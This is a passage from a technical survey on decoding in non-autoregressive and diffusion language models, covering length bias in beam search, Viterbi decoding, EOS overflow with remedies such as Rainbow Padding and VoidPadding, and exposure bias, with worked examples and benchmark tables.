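Huang and colleagues describe three decoders. Greedy decoding follows the most probable link from each position and takes the most probable word at the position it reaches. Lookahead decoding, which produced the 26.6 above, chooses the link and the next word together. In the small graph, both return "Danke". Beam search keeps many partial translations and adds up the probabilities of paths that produce the same words, so it can find the more probable translation, "Danke schön".

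With a beam of 200, the English-German score rose from 26.6 to 27.0, and the Chinese-English score rose from 22.8 to 24.2, slightly above the autoregressive model's 23.9. The very wide beam worked well, but Huang and colleagues had corrected the search for length in two ways. They divided each candidate translation's score by its length raised to a power between 1 and 1.4, which is at least as strong as ordinary length normalisation. They also kept at most ten partial translations of each length, so that no single length could fill the beam.

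### Exact search for the best path

Shao, Ma and Feng (2022), in *Viterbi Decoding of Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, provide an exact search for the most probable path of any given length. It relies on the fact that each link depends only on the current position, not on the words before it. The best path with i positions that ends at position t must therefore extend the best path with i − 1 positions that ends at some earlier position s:

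best(i, t) = max over s of [best(i − 1, s) × l(s, t)] × (probability of the top word at t)

The decoder calculates this for every position and every length, and stores the best s for each. It can then trace the best path of each length back from the last position. In the small graph, the best path with three positions produces "Danke" (0.32), and the best path with four produces "Danke schön" (0.24).

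This shortcut doesn't work for an autoregressive model because each prediction depends on all the earlier words, which is why Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search was so slow. Viterbi decoding, by contrast, is about 13 times as fast as ordinary autoregressive decoding, and lookahead decoding is 14 times as fast.

Shao and colleagues used the method to measure how often lookahead decoding misses the best path, and found that search errors are common in this parallel model too. Without distillation, lookahead decoding found the best path among paths of the same length as its output for only 59.6% of the English-German test sentences. Distillation raised the figure to 70.1%, probably because it makes the model spread its probability over fewer alternatives.

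Without distillation, fixing these errors with Viterbi decoding raised BLEU by an average of 0.33 points over lookahead across four translation directions. Shao and colleagues had adjusted the two decoders' outputs to similar lengths, so the gain came from better paths rather than longer outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search at a fixed length also suggests that fixing search errors improves translations from autoregressive models when length is controlled.

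However, choosing between lengths brings back the bias toward short translations. When Shao and colleagues took the most probable path of any length, the translations became extremely short and their quality fell sharply. To prevent this, they divided the log-probability of each path by its number of positions raised to a power β.

| Output | Log-probability (β = 0) | Corrected score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
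| Danke (3 positions) | −1.14 | −0.38 |
| Danke schön (4 positions) | −1.43 | −0.36 |

Applying the correction with β = 1 changes the top-scoring translation from "Danke" to "Danke schön". Shao and colleagues used β between 0.95 and 1.05, so this parallel model needed about the same length normalisation as an autoregressive one.

These very short outputs are the most probable paths, which are not always the most probable translations. A longer translation can usually take more paths through the graph, so its best path may account for a smaller share of its total probability. In the small graph, this alone ranks "Danke" above "Danke schön". Shao and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show how short the most probable translations would be.

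Viterbi decoding also can't reliably find the most probable translation. When the probabilities of all paths to each translation were added up, Viterbi decoding had found the more probable translation for 41.6% of the sentences and lookahead had found it for 24.4%. Viterbi decoding therefore missed the most probable translation for at least 24.4%.

*A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared two decoders on news headlines. One looked for the most probable path, while the other used beam search to add up the probabilities of paths that produce the same headline and so approximate the most probable headline. At a length of 20% of the source text, the second decoder raised the sum of three scores for overlap with human headlines from 85.0 to 86.2, but the length was again fixed in advance.

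### Comparing beam widths from 5 to 70

*Diving into the Decoding Space of Non-Autoregressive Models via Lexically Constrained Search* (Huang and Zaiane, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between the two kinds of model. Each translation had to contain particular terms, taken from Wiktionary or the European Union's terminology database. The parallel model was a Directed Acyclic Transformer, and both models had the same basic size, vocabulary and English-German training data. The three test sets each contained 414 to 727 sentences.

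The autoregressive model used grid beam search, which keeps separate beams for partial translations with different numbers of required terms. In a single beam, partial translations that had not yet included an improbable term would push out those that had. Huang and Zaiane developed a similar method for the parallel model, called LexMAP, which works on the graph and adds up the probabilities of paths that produce the same words.

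Widening the beam from 5 to 70 lowered the BLEU score of the autoregressive model's top output, while the parallel model's score held steady. The parallel method "does not suffer" from the problem as the autoregressive one does, according to the abstract on the conference website, but is only "less affected" according to the paper itself.

The parallel model's translations were still worse overall. On one test set, it scored 0.8692 on COMET, against 0.8997 for the autoregressive model. Its advantage was that widening the beam did not reduce its quality.

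Huang and Zaiane also found that the autoregressive model's beam candidates mostly shared the same beginning and differed only near the end. The beam soon discards most early alternatives, so the remaining candidates tend to come from the same prefix. The parallel model's candidates were not as strongly biased towards late differences. Widening its beam can therefore add alternatives to an early word, whereas widening an autoregressive beam often adds only new endings.

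The parallel model's beam also covered much more probability than the autoregressive model's. As the beam widened, the total probability of the parallel model's candidates rose from 0.215 to 0.403, while the autoregressive total rose only from 0.009 to 0.014. Huang and Zaiane conclude that the parallel search makes better use of what its model has learned. However, the parallel beam already covered about 24 times as much probability at the narrowest width, so much of the gap probably comes from how the two models distribute probability rather than from the search.

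### Other explanations for the steady score

Length normalisation could account for the result. LexMAP uses a length-normalised score to pick the final translation, to avoid favouring short ones. (The published formula divides the probability by the length, which would favour short outputs. Dividing the log-probability has the intended effect.) Huang and Zaiane do not state whether they also normalised the autoregressive model's scores. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* reports that autoregressive models for translation and speech recognition lost a lot of quality with wide beams when their scores were not normalised, but lost none when they were. If only the parallel model had normalised scores, the comparison might be weak evidence about the effect of parallel prediction.

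LexMAP also stops short translations from pushing longer ones out of the beam. It keeps a separate list of candidates for each length, position in the graph and number of required terms, and compares translations of different lengths only at the end, by their normalised score. A width of 70 therefore means a different amount of search for each model, and the extra lists could explain some of the variety among the parallel model's candidates.

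Neither model could return an empty translation, because every translation had to contain the required terms. The test therefore leaves out the most extreme form of length bias, although a translation could still consist of little more than those terms. Shao and colleagues' very short outputs suggest that the parallel model could show this extreme bias without a length correction.

The parallel model may also have done well because it concentrated its probability on fewer translations. Probability is similarly concentrated in grammatical error correction, where wide beams did no harm. When the best outputs hold much of the probability, a wider beam is less likely to find a bad output that scores higher than the good ones.

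This concentration depends on both training and model type. In *Fuzzy Alignments in Directed Acyclic Graph for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, Ma, Shao and colleagues (2023) further trained a Directed Acyclic Transformer with an objective that rewards partial matches with the human translation. With Viterbi decoding, the average log-probability of its English-German outputs rose from −10.50 to −1.86, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 6. BLEU rose from 26.9 to 27.5. The new objective could have favoured short translations, so Ma and colleagues added a brevity penalty during training.

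Huang and Zaiane tested only one parallel architecture on one task, usually with a single trained model per system. Their additional Chinese-English experiment had only 200 test sentences. Their result may not apply to other parallel models, because Mask-Predict, which has no graph, got worse when it compared more lengths, even with normalised scores.

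## Do diffusion language models still stop too early?

Some diffusion language models still stop too early if the decoder can fill a long canvas in any order. Most of the newest models largely avoid the problem by writing in small blocks from left to right. In EOS overflow, a masked diffusion model fills most of its canvas with EOS tokens, and a longer canvas can make its answers shorter. For example, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) report in *Rainbow Padding* that LLaDA wrote a correct recursive factorial function when given a canvas of 128 positions. With 1,024 positions, it answered the same request with only "Sure," followed by EOS tokens.

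When LLaDA generated text without blocks on a canvas of 1,024 positions, its answers to the competition problems in MATH averaged 1.4 tokens, and 0.1% were correct. It solved only 3.0% of the school-level problems in GSM8K. Dream, a masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, solved none of the MATH problems but 60.6% of those in GSM8K, so the damage varies with the model and the task.

*VoidPadding* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) kept LLaDA's canvas at 512 positions and varied the block size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, on 500 MATH problems and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

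| Block size | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.7 | 39.0 | 43.9 |
| 64 | 76.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| 128 | 71.0 | 37.6 | 43.9 |
| 256 | 45.0 | 30.6 | 42.1 |
| 512 | 28.4 | 16.6 | 44.5 |

Accuracy on GSM8K was just over a third as high with a single block of 512 positions as with blocks of 64. The HumanEval score hardly changed, but Kim and colleagues measured only 11.0% on that benchmark with 1,024 positions. Dream's HumanEval score did fall in Liu and colleagues' tests, from 62.8% with blocks of 64 to 18.9% with a single block of 512.

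Liu and colleagues banned EOS throughout decoding to test whether LLaDA could write well in a single block of 512. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28.4% to 70.7%, so most of the loss came from EOS. They counted only the first answer in each output, because without EOS the model often repeated its reasoning and its answer.

### How EOS spreads backwards

Kim and colleagues trace the problem to instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of instructions and answers. Training programs process several pairs at once and pad the shorter ones to a common length, usually with EOS. This is harmless for an autoregressive model, because training ignores the padding and earlier positions don't depend on later ones. A masked diffusion model, however, learns to predict the padding like any other text. If the longest answer in a group has 1,000 tokens and another has 50, the shorter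 one adds about 950 examples of EOS at late positions.

The model therefore learns that late positions nearly always contain EOS. Kim and colleagues found that LLaDA gave EOS a probability close to 1 at the end of a 1,024-position canvas before it had written anything. Liu and colleagues trained a version of LLaDA with EOS padding and found that, on a fully masked canvas, the average probability of EOS at each position closely matched the share of training answers that ended before that position.

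The decoder fills the positions with the most confident predictions first, so it starts by placing EOS at the end. Because those EOS tokens are evidence that the answer is short, the model then assigns EOS a higher probability at earlier positions too.

Liu and colleagues describe this process in a two-stage theorem. Let F(m) be the share of training answers with at most m tokens. In the first stage, the canvas is fully masked, and the theorem assumes that

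P(EOS at position i) = F(i − 1)

Once this exceeds one half, no other token can be more probable, so the decoder writes EOS at any such position it chooses to fill. Let r be the first of these positions. In the second stage, every position from r onwards contains EOS, and the model now assumes that the answer has fewer than r tokens:

P(EOS at position i, given EOS from r onwards) = F(i − 1) / F(r − 1)

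Suppose half of the training answers have fewer than 200 tokens and a quarter have fewer than 80. At first, EOS is the top prediction from about position 200 onwards. Once the decoder has filled those positions with EOS, EOS becomes the top prediction back to about position 80, because half of the answers under 200 tokens are also under 80. If the decoder fills those positions with EOS too, EOS becomes the top prediction back to about the median length of the answers under 80 tokens.

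The theorem gives the token the decoder will write at a position but not the position it will choose. The same formula may explain why it would choose positions next to existing EOS tokens. Nearly all answers under 200 tokens are also under 199, so EOS is almost certain at the position just before a run of EOS tokens that starts there. Extending the run from position 200 back to 80 takes 120 such steps, with an average probability of about 99.4% each. A decoder that fills in its most confident predictions first will take these steps before writing any less probable word, even though an answer under 200 tokens has only a 50% chance of being under 80.

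The theorem does not account for the user's question. A real model should predict a longer answer for a hard problem than for a simple one, and the close match that Liu and colleagues measured was an average over many prompts. They tested the second stage more directly on one of LLaDA's failures. Each time the decoder wrote an EOS, they prevented the other positions from attending to it. The first EOS tokens still appeared at the end of the canvas, but they no longer spread, and the model solved the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that the second stage is the main cause of overflow, although this test covered only one output.

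Padding may not explain every answer that stops early. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) annotated 200 faulty outputs from diffusion models running without blocks. They found premature termination, either by EOS or by an abrupt separator, in 18% of LLaDA's faulty outputs and 13% of Dream's. Because the sample contained only faulty outputs, these percentages do not show how often the models stop early in general. Guo and Tan attribute the early stops to pieces of text that the decoder fills in separately and that then fail to join grammatically. Their main tests used models without instruction tuning, so the padding that Kim and colleagues blame is unlikely to be the only cause.

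### How overflow differs from length bias

EOS overflow and length bias in beam search both produce answers that are too short or empty, but for different reasons. Beam search returns an empty output when that output scores higher than every full translation. In EOS overflow, the decoder writes EOS where it is very probable and cannot change it later, without ever comparing a short answer with a long one.

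The training data also play different roles. An autoregressive model gives some probability to an immediate EOS even though its training data may contain no empty outputs. A masked diffusion model that predicts EOS near the end of a long canvas is accurately reflecting its padded training data, and the harm comes from treating this padding as evidence about the answer.

In the example above, the decoder reaches a short answer through steps that each look almost certain, although the answer as a whole is much less certain. This resembles the garden-path problem in greedy search more than it resembles length bias. More search might therefore help a diffusion model in a case where it would hurt an autoregressive one. Length normalisation would not stop EOS from spreading, because it corrects the scores of complete answers, which this decoder does not compute.

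Both kinds of model use a single EOS symbol for too many purposes. In autoregressive translation, it has to mark the end of sentences of every length, and in LLaDA it also fills unused space.

### Blocks and new padding symbols

Block decoding prevents overflow by stopping the decoder from writing at the end of the canvas until it has filled the beginning. With blocks of 64 positions, for instance, the decoder can't write EOS at position 200 until it has filled the first 192. Kim and colleagues object that this gives up much of the freedom to fill positions in any order, and that the best number of blocks differs between tasks.

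Kim and colleagues' own remedy, Rainbow Padding, changes the training data instead. Each answer ends with one EOS, followed by seven padding symbols that repeat in a fixed order. When the answer's length is uncertain, any of the seven could belong at a given late position, so each should get a probability of around one seventh. Kim and colleagues found that no padding symbol had a probability above 0.2 at the start of decoding. The decoder therefore tends to write words first and fill the unused space later.

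They trained two versions of LLaDA that differed only in their padding and tested them on a canvas of 1,024 positions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a sample of more than 100 MATH problems, with the average answer length in brackets.

| Number of blocks | EOS padding | Seven rotating symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (1.4 tokens) | 34.3 (286 tokens) |
| 4 | 4.8 (81 tokens) | 34.3 (286 tokens) |
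| 16 | 25.7 (305 tokens) | 34.3 (284 tokens) |

Rotating through several padding symbols matters. With a single new symbol, LLaDA scored 15.9% on GSM8K, below the 40.2% it scored with EOS padding, because the model became as confident about the new symbol as it had been about EOS. Three symbols raised the score to 58.3% and seven to 79.6%, while 20 gave no further gain. Choosing the symbols at random didn't work, because the model failed to learn where padding belonged.

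Rainbow Padding also improves models already instruction-tuned with EOS padding. About six hours of further training on two H200 GPUs raised LLaDA's score from 3.0% to 72.7% on GSM8K and from 0.1% to 21.9% on MATH.

But a model that no longer stops too early may write for too long. With the rotating symbols, Dream's answers to MATH problems averaged 942 tokens on a canvas of 1,024 positions and 470 on a canvas of 512, and accuracy was about the same on both. LLaDA used only 286 tokens, so Dream probably kept writing after it had finished its answer.

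Lowering the probability of EOS during decoding requires no training, but it has a similar drawback. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, LLaDA answered a question about the slope of a line, then invented and solved more problems until the canvas was full.

Liu and colleagues' method, VoidPadding, uses EOS only to mark the end of the answer and a single separate symbol, VOID, for padding. Decoding stops once every position before the first EOS contains a token. The method also bans the decoder from writing VOID. With one block of 512 tokens, LLaDA scored 78.6% on GSM8K with the ban and 14.4% without it, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that one new symbol isn't enough by itself.

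VoidPadding also saves computation, because the decoder doesn't have to fill the rest of the canvas after the answer ends. With Dream, it cut the average number of passes through the model from 512 to 227. But it doesn't fix every problem with large blocks. LLaDA scored 41.6% on MATH with blocks of 128 but 27.6% with one block of 512.

### Changing the length of the canvas

Short canvases are also a problem, because they cut answers off. When Liu and colleagues gave LLaDA only 64 positions, it averaged 39.4% across four mathematics and programming tests. Several methods therefore start with a short canvas and expand it when needed.

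DAEDAL (2025) adds positions when the model gives EOS a low probability near the end of the canvas, which suggests that the answer doesn't fit. ρ-EOS (2026) adjusts the length according to how densely the model predicts EOS. Both work without further training, but they rely on the same signal that causes overflow. Liu and colleagues' VoidExpansion uses the probability of VOID instead. It needs a model trained with VoidPadding, and it chooses the length before decoding starts.

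The table compares the average scores on the four tests.

| Method | Starting with 64 positions | Starting with 256 positions, in blocks of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| DAEDAL | 50.8 | 23.5 |
| ρ-EOS | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| VoidExpansion | 51.3 | 50.0 |

Without any retraining, DAEDAL did almost as well as VoidExpansion when starting from 64 positions, but its average score fell by more than half with large blocks. At that starting length, VoidExpansion was about twice as fast as DAEDAL overall but somewhat slower on the two mathematics tests.

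Adding masks can also change what a diffusion model predicts elsewhere, since every position can attend to every other. To address this, *CARVE* (Bouhedja, Mohamed and Shang, 2026) inserts masks at regular intervals during generation, where the model is least certain, and runs the model with and without them. It keeps the extra masks only if the predictions for the unfilled positions remain similar on average.

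If the method attempts an expansion every I steps, it needs about 1 + 1/I times as many passes through the model until the canvas reaches its maximum length. Stopping at the first EOS often saves more passes than these attempts add. Across three models, average accuracy over four tests was only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than with a fixed canvas, and DAEDAL did slightly better than CARVE on one model.

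For some tasks, the input indicates the right length. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a lip-reading system that predicts the transcript's length from the video and tries several plausible lengths. Like the remedies above, the system uses one EOS to end the text and a separate symbol for padding.

### Filling a gap of unknown length

A diffusion model can also fill a gap in an existing text, such as a missing line in a program. Text already follows the gap, so the model can't use EOS to leave part of it unused, and someone has to choose the number of positions in advance. Liu, Yang and Su (2026), in *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly*, gave LLaDA gaps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 positions for single missing lines of code. With the best of these lengths, 55.8% of the completed programs worked, compared with 87.6% when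 the gap was the length of the original line.

They found that the model's first predictions give some information about the right length. For a gap of L positions, let Φ(L) be the average probability of the top token at each position before the decoder has filled any of them. Φ(L) has a small peak near the correct length, but it tends to fall as the gap gets longer. Choosing the length with the highest Φ(L) would therefore favour gaps that are too short, a form of length bias.

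To correct this, Liu, Yang and Su estimated the typical confidence B(L) for each length from 100 examples, leaving out lengths close to the correct one. They then compared lengths by

Φ(L) / B(L)

Suppose the average confidence is 0.60 for a gap of four positions and 0.50 for a gap of ten, while the typical values for those lengths are 0.60 and 0.40. The uncorrected score is higher for four positions, but dividing each average by its typical value gives 1.00 and 1.25, so the corrected score is higher for ten.

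Their method, CAL, starts with a gap of a given length and tries longer and shorter ones until the corrected score stops improving. The table shows the percentage of programs that worked with LLaDA's base model.

| Starting length | Fixed length | With CAL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.7 | 70.4 |
| 8 | 51.0 | 73.6 |
| 16 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| 32 | 49.0 | 52.6 |

The search needed about 14 extra passes through the model on average. It helped least from a starting length of 32, probably because it often stopped before reaching the correct length, which averaged about ten tokens. Even the best result was well below the 87.6% achieved with the true length.

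### Inserting tokens instead of filling masks

*Beyond Masks* (Ding, Ding et al., 2026) removes the canvas. Its model learns to restore tokens randomly deleted from training texts. To generate a text, the model starts from an empty sequence and inserts tokens wherever it predicts they are missing. It needs no masks or padding, so its inputs never contain the long runs of EOS that cause overflow.

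The model learns a score for every possible insertion. For a particular training text, the target is

(number of ways the new fragment fits the text) / (number of ways the old fragment fits the text)

A fragment fits if its words occur in the text in the same order, possibly with other words between them. Suppose the text is "the cat saw the dog" and only one "the" is left. This fragment fits in two ways, because it could be either "the". The fragment "the dog" also fits in two ways, so inserting "dog" after "the" has a target of 2/2 = 1. The fragment "the cat" fits in only one way, so inserting "cat" has a target of 1/2. The targets for all possible insertions add up to 4, the number of missing words. By learning these targets, the model also learns how much text is missing.

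On texts of varying length, Ding and colleagues trained their model up to 3.4 times as fast as a masked diffusion model and generated text up to 3.8 times as fast. Its output lengths also matched the data better. An existing model such as LLaDA can't simply switch to this method, because it has learned to fill masks rather than insert tokens. Their model also can't shorten a text that has become too long, because it can't delete tokens while generating.

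Related models make different compromises. FlexMDM keeps the masks but learns to insert more of them. Edit Flows can insert, delete and replace tokens, but its training is more complicated. Insertion Language Models add only one token at a time and use a separate network to decide when to stop, so they could stop too early even without padding.

### The newest diffusion models

*Match the Canvas, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that the training recipes for LLaDA and Dream still use EOS padding, but finds no sign of overflow when the decoder works in blocks of 32. In these tests, longer canvases led to longer answers. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.1% with 128 positions to 79.1% with 512. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, it rose from 24.1% to 49.8%, probably because 128 positions were too few for many of the programs. EOS padding therefore seems to cause serious harm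 only when the blocks are large.

Many recent models use small blocks. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists a block size of 32 for Nvidia's Nemotron diffusion models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. LLaDA2.1-mini also writes block by block. According to *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it can change tokens within the current block, so it could replace a misplaced EOS there.

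Some developers have also changed the padding. The training method in *DiCALM* (2026) adds EOS only up to the end of an answer's last block and fills any remaining space with a separate symbol. With blocks of 32, an answer would have at most about 32 EOS tokens after it, however long the other answers were.

Google's DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens, the size at which LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 45.0%. But DiffusionGemma can revise its tokens, so an early EOS isn't final. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it was also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, which should discourage it from stopping too early. We don't know whether this prevents overflow completely, but testing it on the same questions with different block sizes, as Liu and colleagues did with LLaDA, would help to find out.

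## Do diffusion models suffer from exposure bias?

Diffusion models suffer from exposure bias if they generate in several steps. Exposure bias arises when a model has to continue from its own output, whether or not it writes from left to right. A diffusion model uses the result of each step as the input to the next, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A one-pass translation model doesn't reuse its output this way, but as a result it produces words that don't fit together.

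### How errors build up in an image

Researchers first analysed the problem in models that generate images. These models learn to remove noise from true images. A common recipe mixes a true image x₀ with pure noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The noise level t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). Given x_t, the model learns to predict the difference v = x₁ − x₀. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted difference at each of K steps:

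next image = current image − (predicted v)/K

In training, the noisy image always comes from a true image. In generation, it comes from the model's own earlier steps.

Suppose one pixel starts at 6 and should end at 2. The correct v is 4, so the pixel should fall by 1 at each of four steps. Suppose the model's prediction of v is too small by 0.8 on images like those in training. Without exposure bias, the error would stay at 0.8 at every step. Exposure bias makes the error grow as the pixel moves away from the correct path, in this example by twice the distance.

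| Noise level | Correct path | Without exposure bias | With exposure bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.95 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.63 |

Even without exposure bias, the pixel ends 0.8 too high, because the same small error adds up over four steps. Exposure bias roughly doubles this final error.

### Correcting image models

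Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, proposed adding extra noise during training to imitate the model's own errors. Their models mix image and noise in slightly different proportions, set by a number ᾱ between 0 and 1. The training input becomes

y = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) (ε + γξ)

where ε is the noise the model has to predict, ξ is the extra noise and γ is its strength. The model therefore learns to work from inputs that are slightly wrong. The method assumes that the model's errors look like random noise, and for simplicity it uses the same γ at every noise level.

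Their follow-up, *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023), corrects the problem during generation instead. The model predicts too much noise when it works on its own images, so the method, epsilon scaling, shrinks each prediction slightly. This requires no retraining or extra computation, according to *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Discriminator Guided Diffusion Models* (2023). Epsilon scaling also reduced the measured exposure bias on two sets of images and brought the size of the predictions closer to their size in training.

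*Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Yu and Zhan, 2025) examines which parts of an image exposure bias affects. Yu and Zhan added noise to true images, let a model remove it, and compared the partly cleaned images with true images at the same noise level. The model's images had too little contrast in their broad shapes throughout the process, and too little in their fine details near the end. Their method therefore splits the image into broad shapes and fine details at each step, amplifies whichever lacks contrast, and recombines them. This adds about 0.4% to the generation time.

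The table compares these corrections on ADM, a widely used image model, when it generates small pictures of animals and vehicles. The score is FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.36 | 6.57 | 4.43 |
| Input perturbation | 6.89 | 4.25 | 2.92 |
| Epsilon scaling | 5.15 | 3.37 | 2.49 |
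| Frequency correction | 4.56 | 2.65 | 2.25 |

All three corrections help, but they may not be correcting exposure bias alone. A few large steps follow the ideal path only roughly, which is a separate source of error, so uncorrected images improve with more steps even though errors have more chances to build up. AMED is designed to reduce the error from large steps. When Yu and Zhan tested it, their correction improved FID only from 7.59 to 7.01 at its lowest setting, and epsilon scaling improved it only to 7.53. Some of the larger gains on ADM may therefore come from compensating for large steps.

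Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, train a model on its own mistakes. Starting from a noisy version of a true image, the model takes one step. The method then mixes the result with the original noise at several levels and trains the model to get back to the true image x₀ from each mixture. At noise level t, the training target is

v = (current image − x₀)/t

In the pixel example, the model's first step brings the pixel to 5.2 at noise level 0.75. The target is then (5.2 − 2)/0.75, or about 4.27, instead of 4. Subtracting three quarters of that target from 5.2 gives exactly 2.

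Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 286,119 captioned images. The score on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes, rose from 0.63 to 0.70 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.78 with SOAR. A score for correctly written text in images rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.67 with SOAR. Both methods used 10,000 updates, but SOAR used more computation because it runs the model more often in each update. They had not yet measured whether SOAR makes the images less varied.

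The method assumes that the true image is still the right target after the model makes a mistake. This is reasonable after one step, but after many steps the model might be generating a different but equally good image.

### Two mismatches in text

In a masked diffusion language model, the input during generation can differ from the training input in two ways. It may contain wrong tokens that the model has filled in, while training shows only true tokens. Its hidden positions may also follow an order, while training hides positions at random. Suppose the correct answer is "she went home by bus", and let ? mark a hidden position. The input "she ? home by car" contains a wrong token. If the model fills in tokens from left to right, the hidden positions are always at the end, as in "she went ? ? ?".

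| Situation | Possible input |
|---|---|
| Training | she ? home ? bus |
| Generation with a content mismatch | she ? house ? bus |
| Generation with a pattern mismatch | she went home ? ? |

Left-to-right models have only the content mismatch, because in both training and use they predict each token from all the earlier tokens and none of the later ones.

Random masking almost never produces the pattern that occurs when a model generates text in blocks. If training masks 32 of an answer's 64 tokens at random, the chance that they are exactly the last 32 is about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

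### Measuring the mismatch

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *MemDLM*, measured exposure bias in a masked diffusion model as a ratio:

(loss on self-generated context) / (loss on true context)

The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct tokens at the hidden positions. Pei and colleagues create the true context by hiding a random share of the correct answer. To create the self-generated context, they start the model from a fully masked answer and have it fill in its own tokens until the same share remains hidden. A ratio of 1 between the two losses means the model predicts the correct answer equally well in both cases. With ordinary training, the ratio rose steeply as generation went on.

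This measure probably overstates the problem. If the correct answer is "Danke schön" and the model starts with "Vielen", it should continue with "Dank", but the ratio penalises it for not predicting "schön". Even a perfect model could therefore have a ratio well above 1. The ratio also can't separate the two mismatches, because the model's own context differs from the training input in both content and pattern.

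Pei and colleagues' training method, also called MemDLM, imitates a short stretch of generation. Before each update, it hides more of the answer and adapts a small set of temporary weights while the model restores the text in two stages. It then trains the main model with these weights in place. The ratio rose much less after this training, even when the model no longer used the temporary weights.

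The table shows accuracy on two tests that require a model to find information in texts of about 8,000 tokens. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

| Model and test | Baseline | MemDLM in training only | MemDLM in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-MoE, tracking variables | 78.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LLaDA2.1-mini, questions about scattered facts | 47.4 | 55.0 | 57.0 |

These large gains are weak evidence about exposure bias. The visible tokens in MemDLM's imitation still come from the correct answer, so the model is never trained on its own mistakes. The tests also need only short answers, so errors have little chance to build up. Pei and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better memory for long prompts. Accuracy on an easier version of the scattered-facts test fell from 68.4% with two imitation steps to 64.4% with three and 59.0% with four. If practice at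 generation were the main benefit, more steps should have helped. MemDLM also takes 2.1 times as long to train as the baseline.

### Training on the model's own predictions

Asada and Miwa (2026), in *Principled Self-Correction in Discrete Diffusion*, address the content mismatch by training a model to correct its own text.

1. Hide random tokens of the correct answer and have the model predict the whole answer.
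2. Hide random tokens of that prediction, at the same rate, and have the model predict the answer again.
3. Continue for K rounds, compare every prediction with the correct answer, and add up the losses.

Suppose the correct answer is "she went home" and the model predicts "she home home". Its next input might be "she home ?", but its target is still the whole correct sentence, so it learns to replace the misplaced "home" with "went". A left-to-right model trained with scheduled sampling can't learn to do this, because it can't change an earlier word.

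Asada and Miwa also changed the decoder. At each step, their model predicts the whole answer, and the decoder decides which tokens to mask again. It chooses the tokens with the highest scores:

score = uncertainty + 1.5 × √(ln s / (n + 1))

Here s is the current step number and n is how many times the decoder has already masked that position. Uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the two highest token probabilities. At step 10, a token with an uncertainty of 0.1 that has been masked once scores 1.71, while one with an uncertainty of 0.6 that has been masked five times scores 1.53. The decoder therefore rechecks the more confident token first, which gives it a chance to catch mistakes it made with high confidence.

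They tested both changes on diffusion models built from Llama models of three sizes. The baseline used ordinary training and remasked tokens at random. The table shows how faithful the models' news summaries were to the source articles, as scored by GPT-4.1-mini from 0 to 100.

| Model size | Baseline | New training only | New decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 27.2 | 25.7 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
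| 3 billion | 41.8 | 44.0 | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| 8 billion | 50.9 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 66.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the decoder. Training on the model's own predictions adds only 3 to 4 points on top of the new decoder. The decoder's gain comes mostly from masking uncertain tokens instead of random ones. In the smallest model, the extra term that favours rarely masked tokens raised the score by only 1.7 points.

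On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the two changes contributed more equally. Accuracy was 46.9% for the baseline, 52.8% with the new training alone, 53.6% with the new decoder alone and 57.3% with both.

More rounds of self-correction did not always help. On validation data for the news summaries, faithfulness rose from 44.1 with ordinary training to 48.0 with three rounds, then fell to 39.3 with five. Asada and Miwa suggest that too many rounds train the model on increasingly noisy text. Training with three rounds also took 2.24 times as long.

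### Training in blocks

*Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the pattern mismatch by training diffusion models one block at a time, which is how many of them generate text. For each training answer, the method picks one block, shows all the text before it, hides all the text after it and masks random tokens inside it. Only predictions within the block count towards the loss.

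They fine-tuned LLaDA on mathematical problems and solutions, with equal computation for each method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.1 | 31.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.7 | 29.6 |
| Two-step training on the model's own predictions | 70.8 | 32.6 |
| Blockwise fine-tuning | 76.0 | 34.2 |

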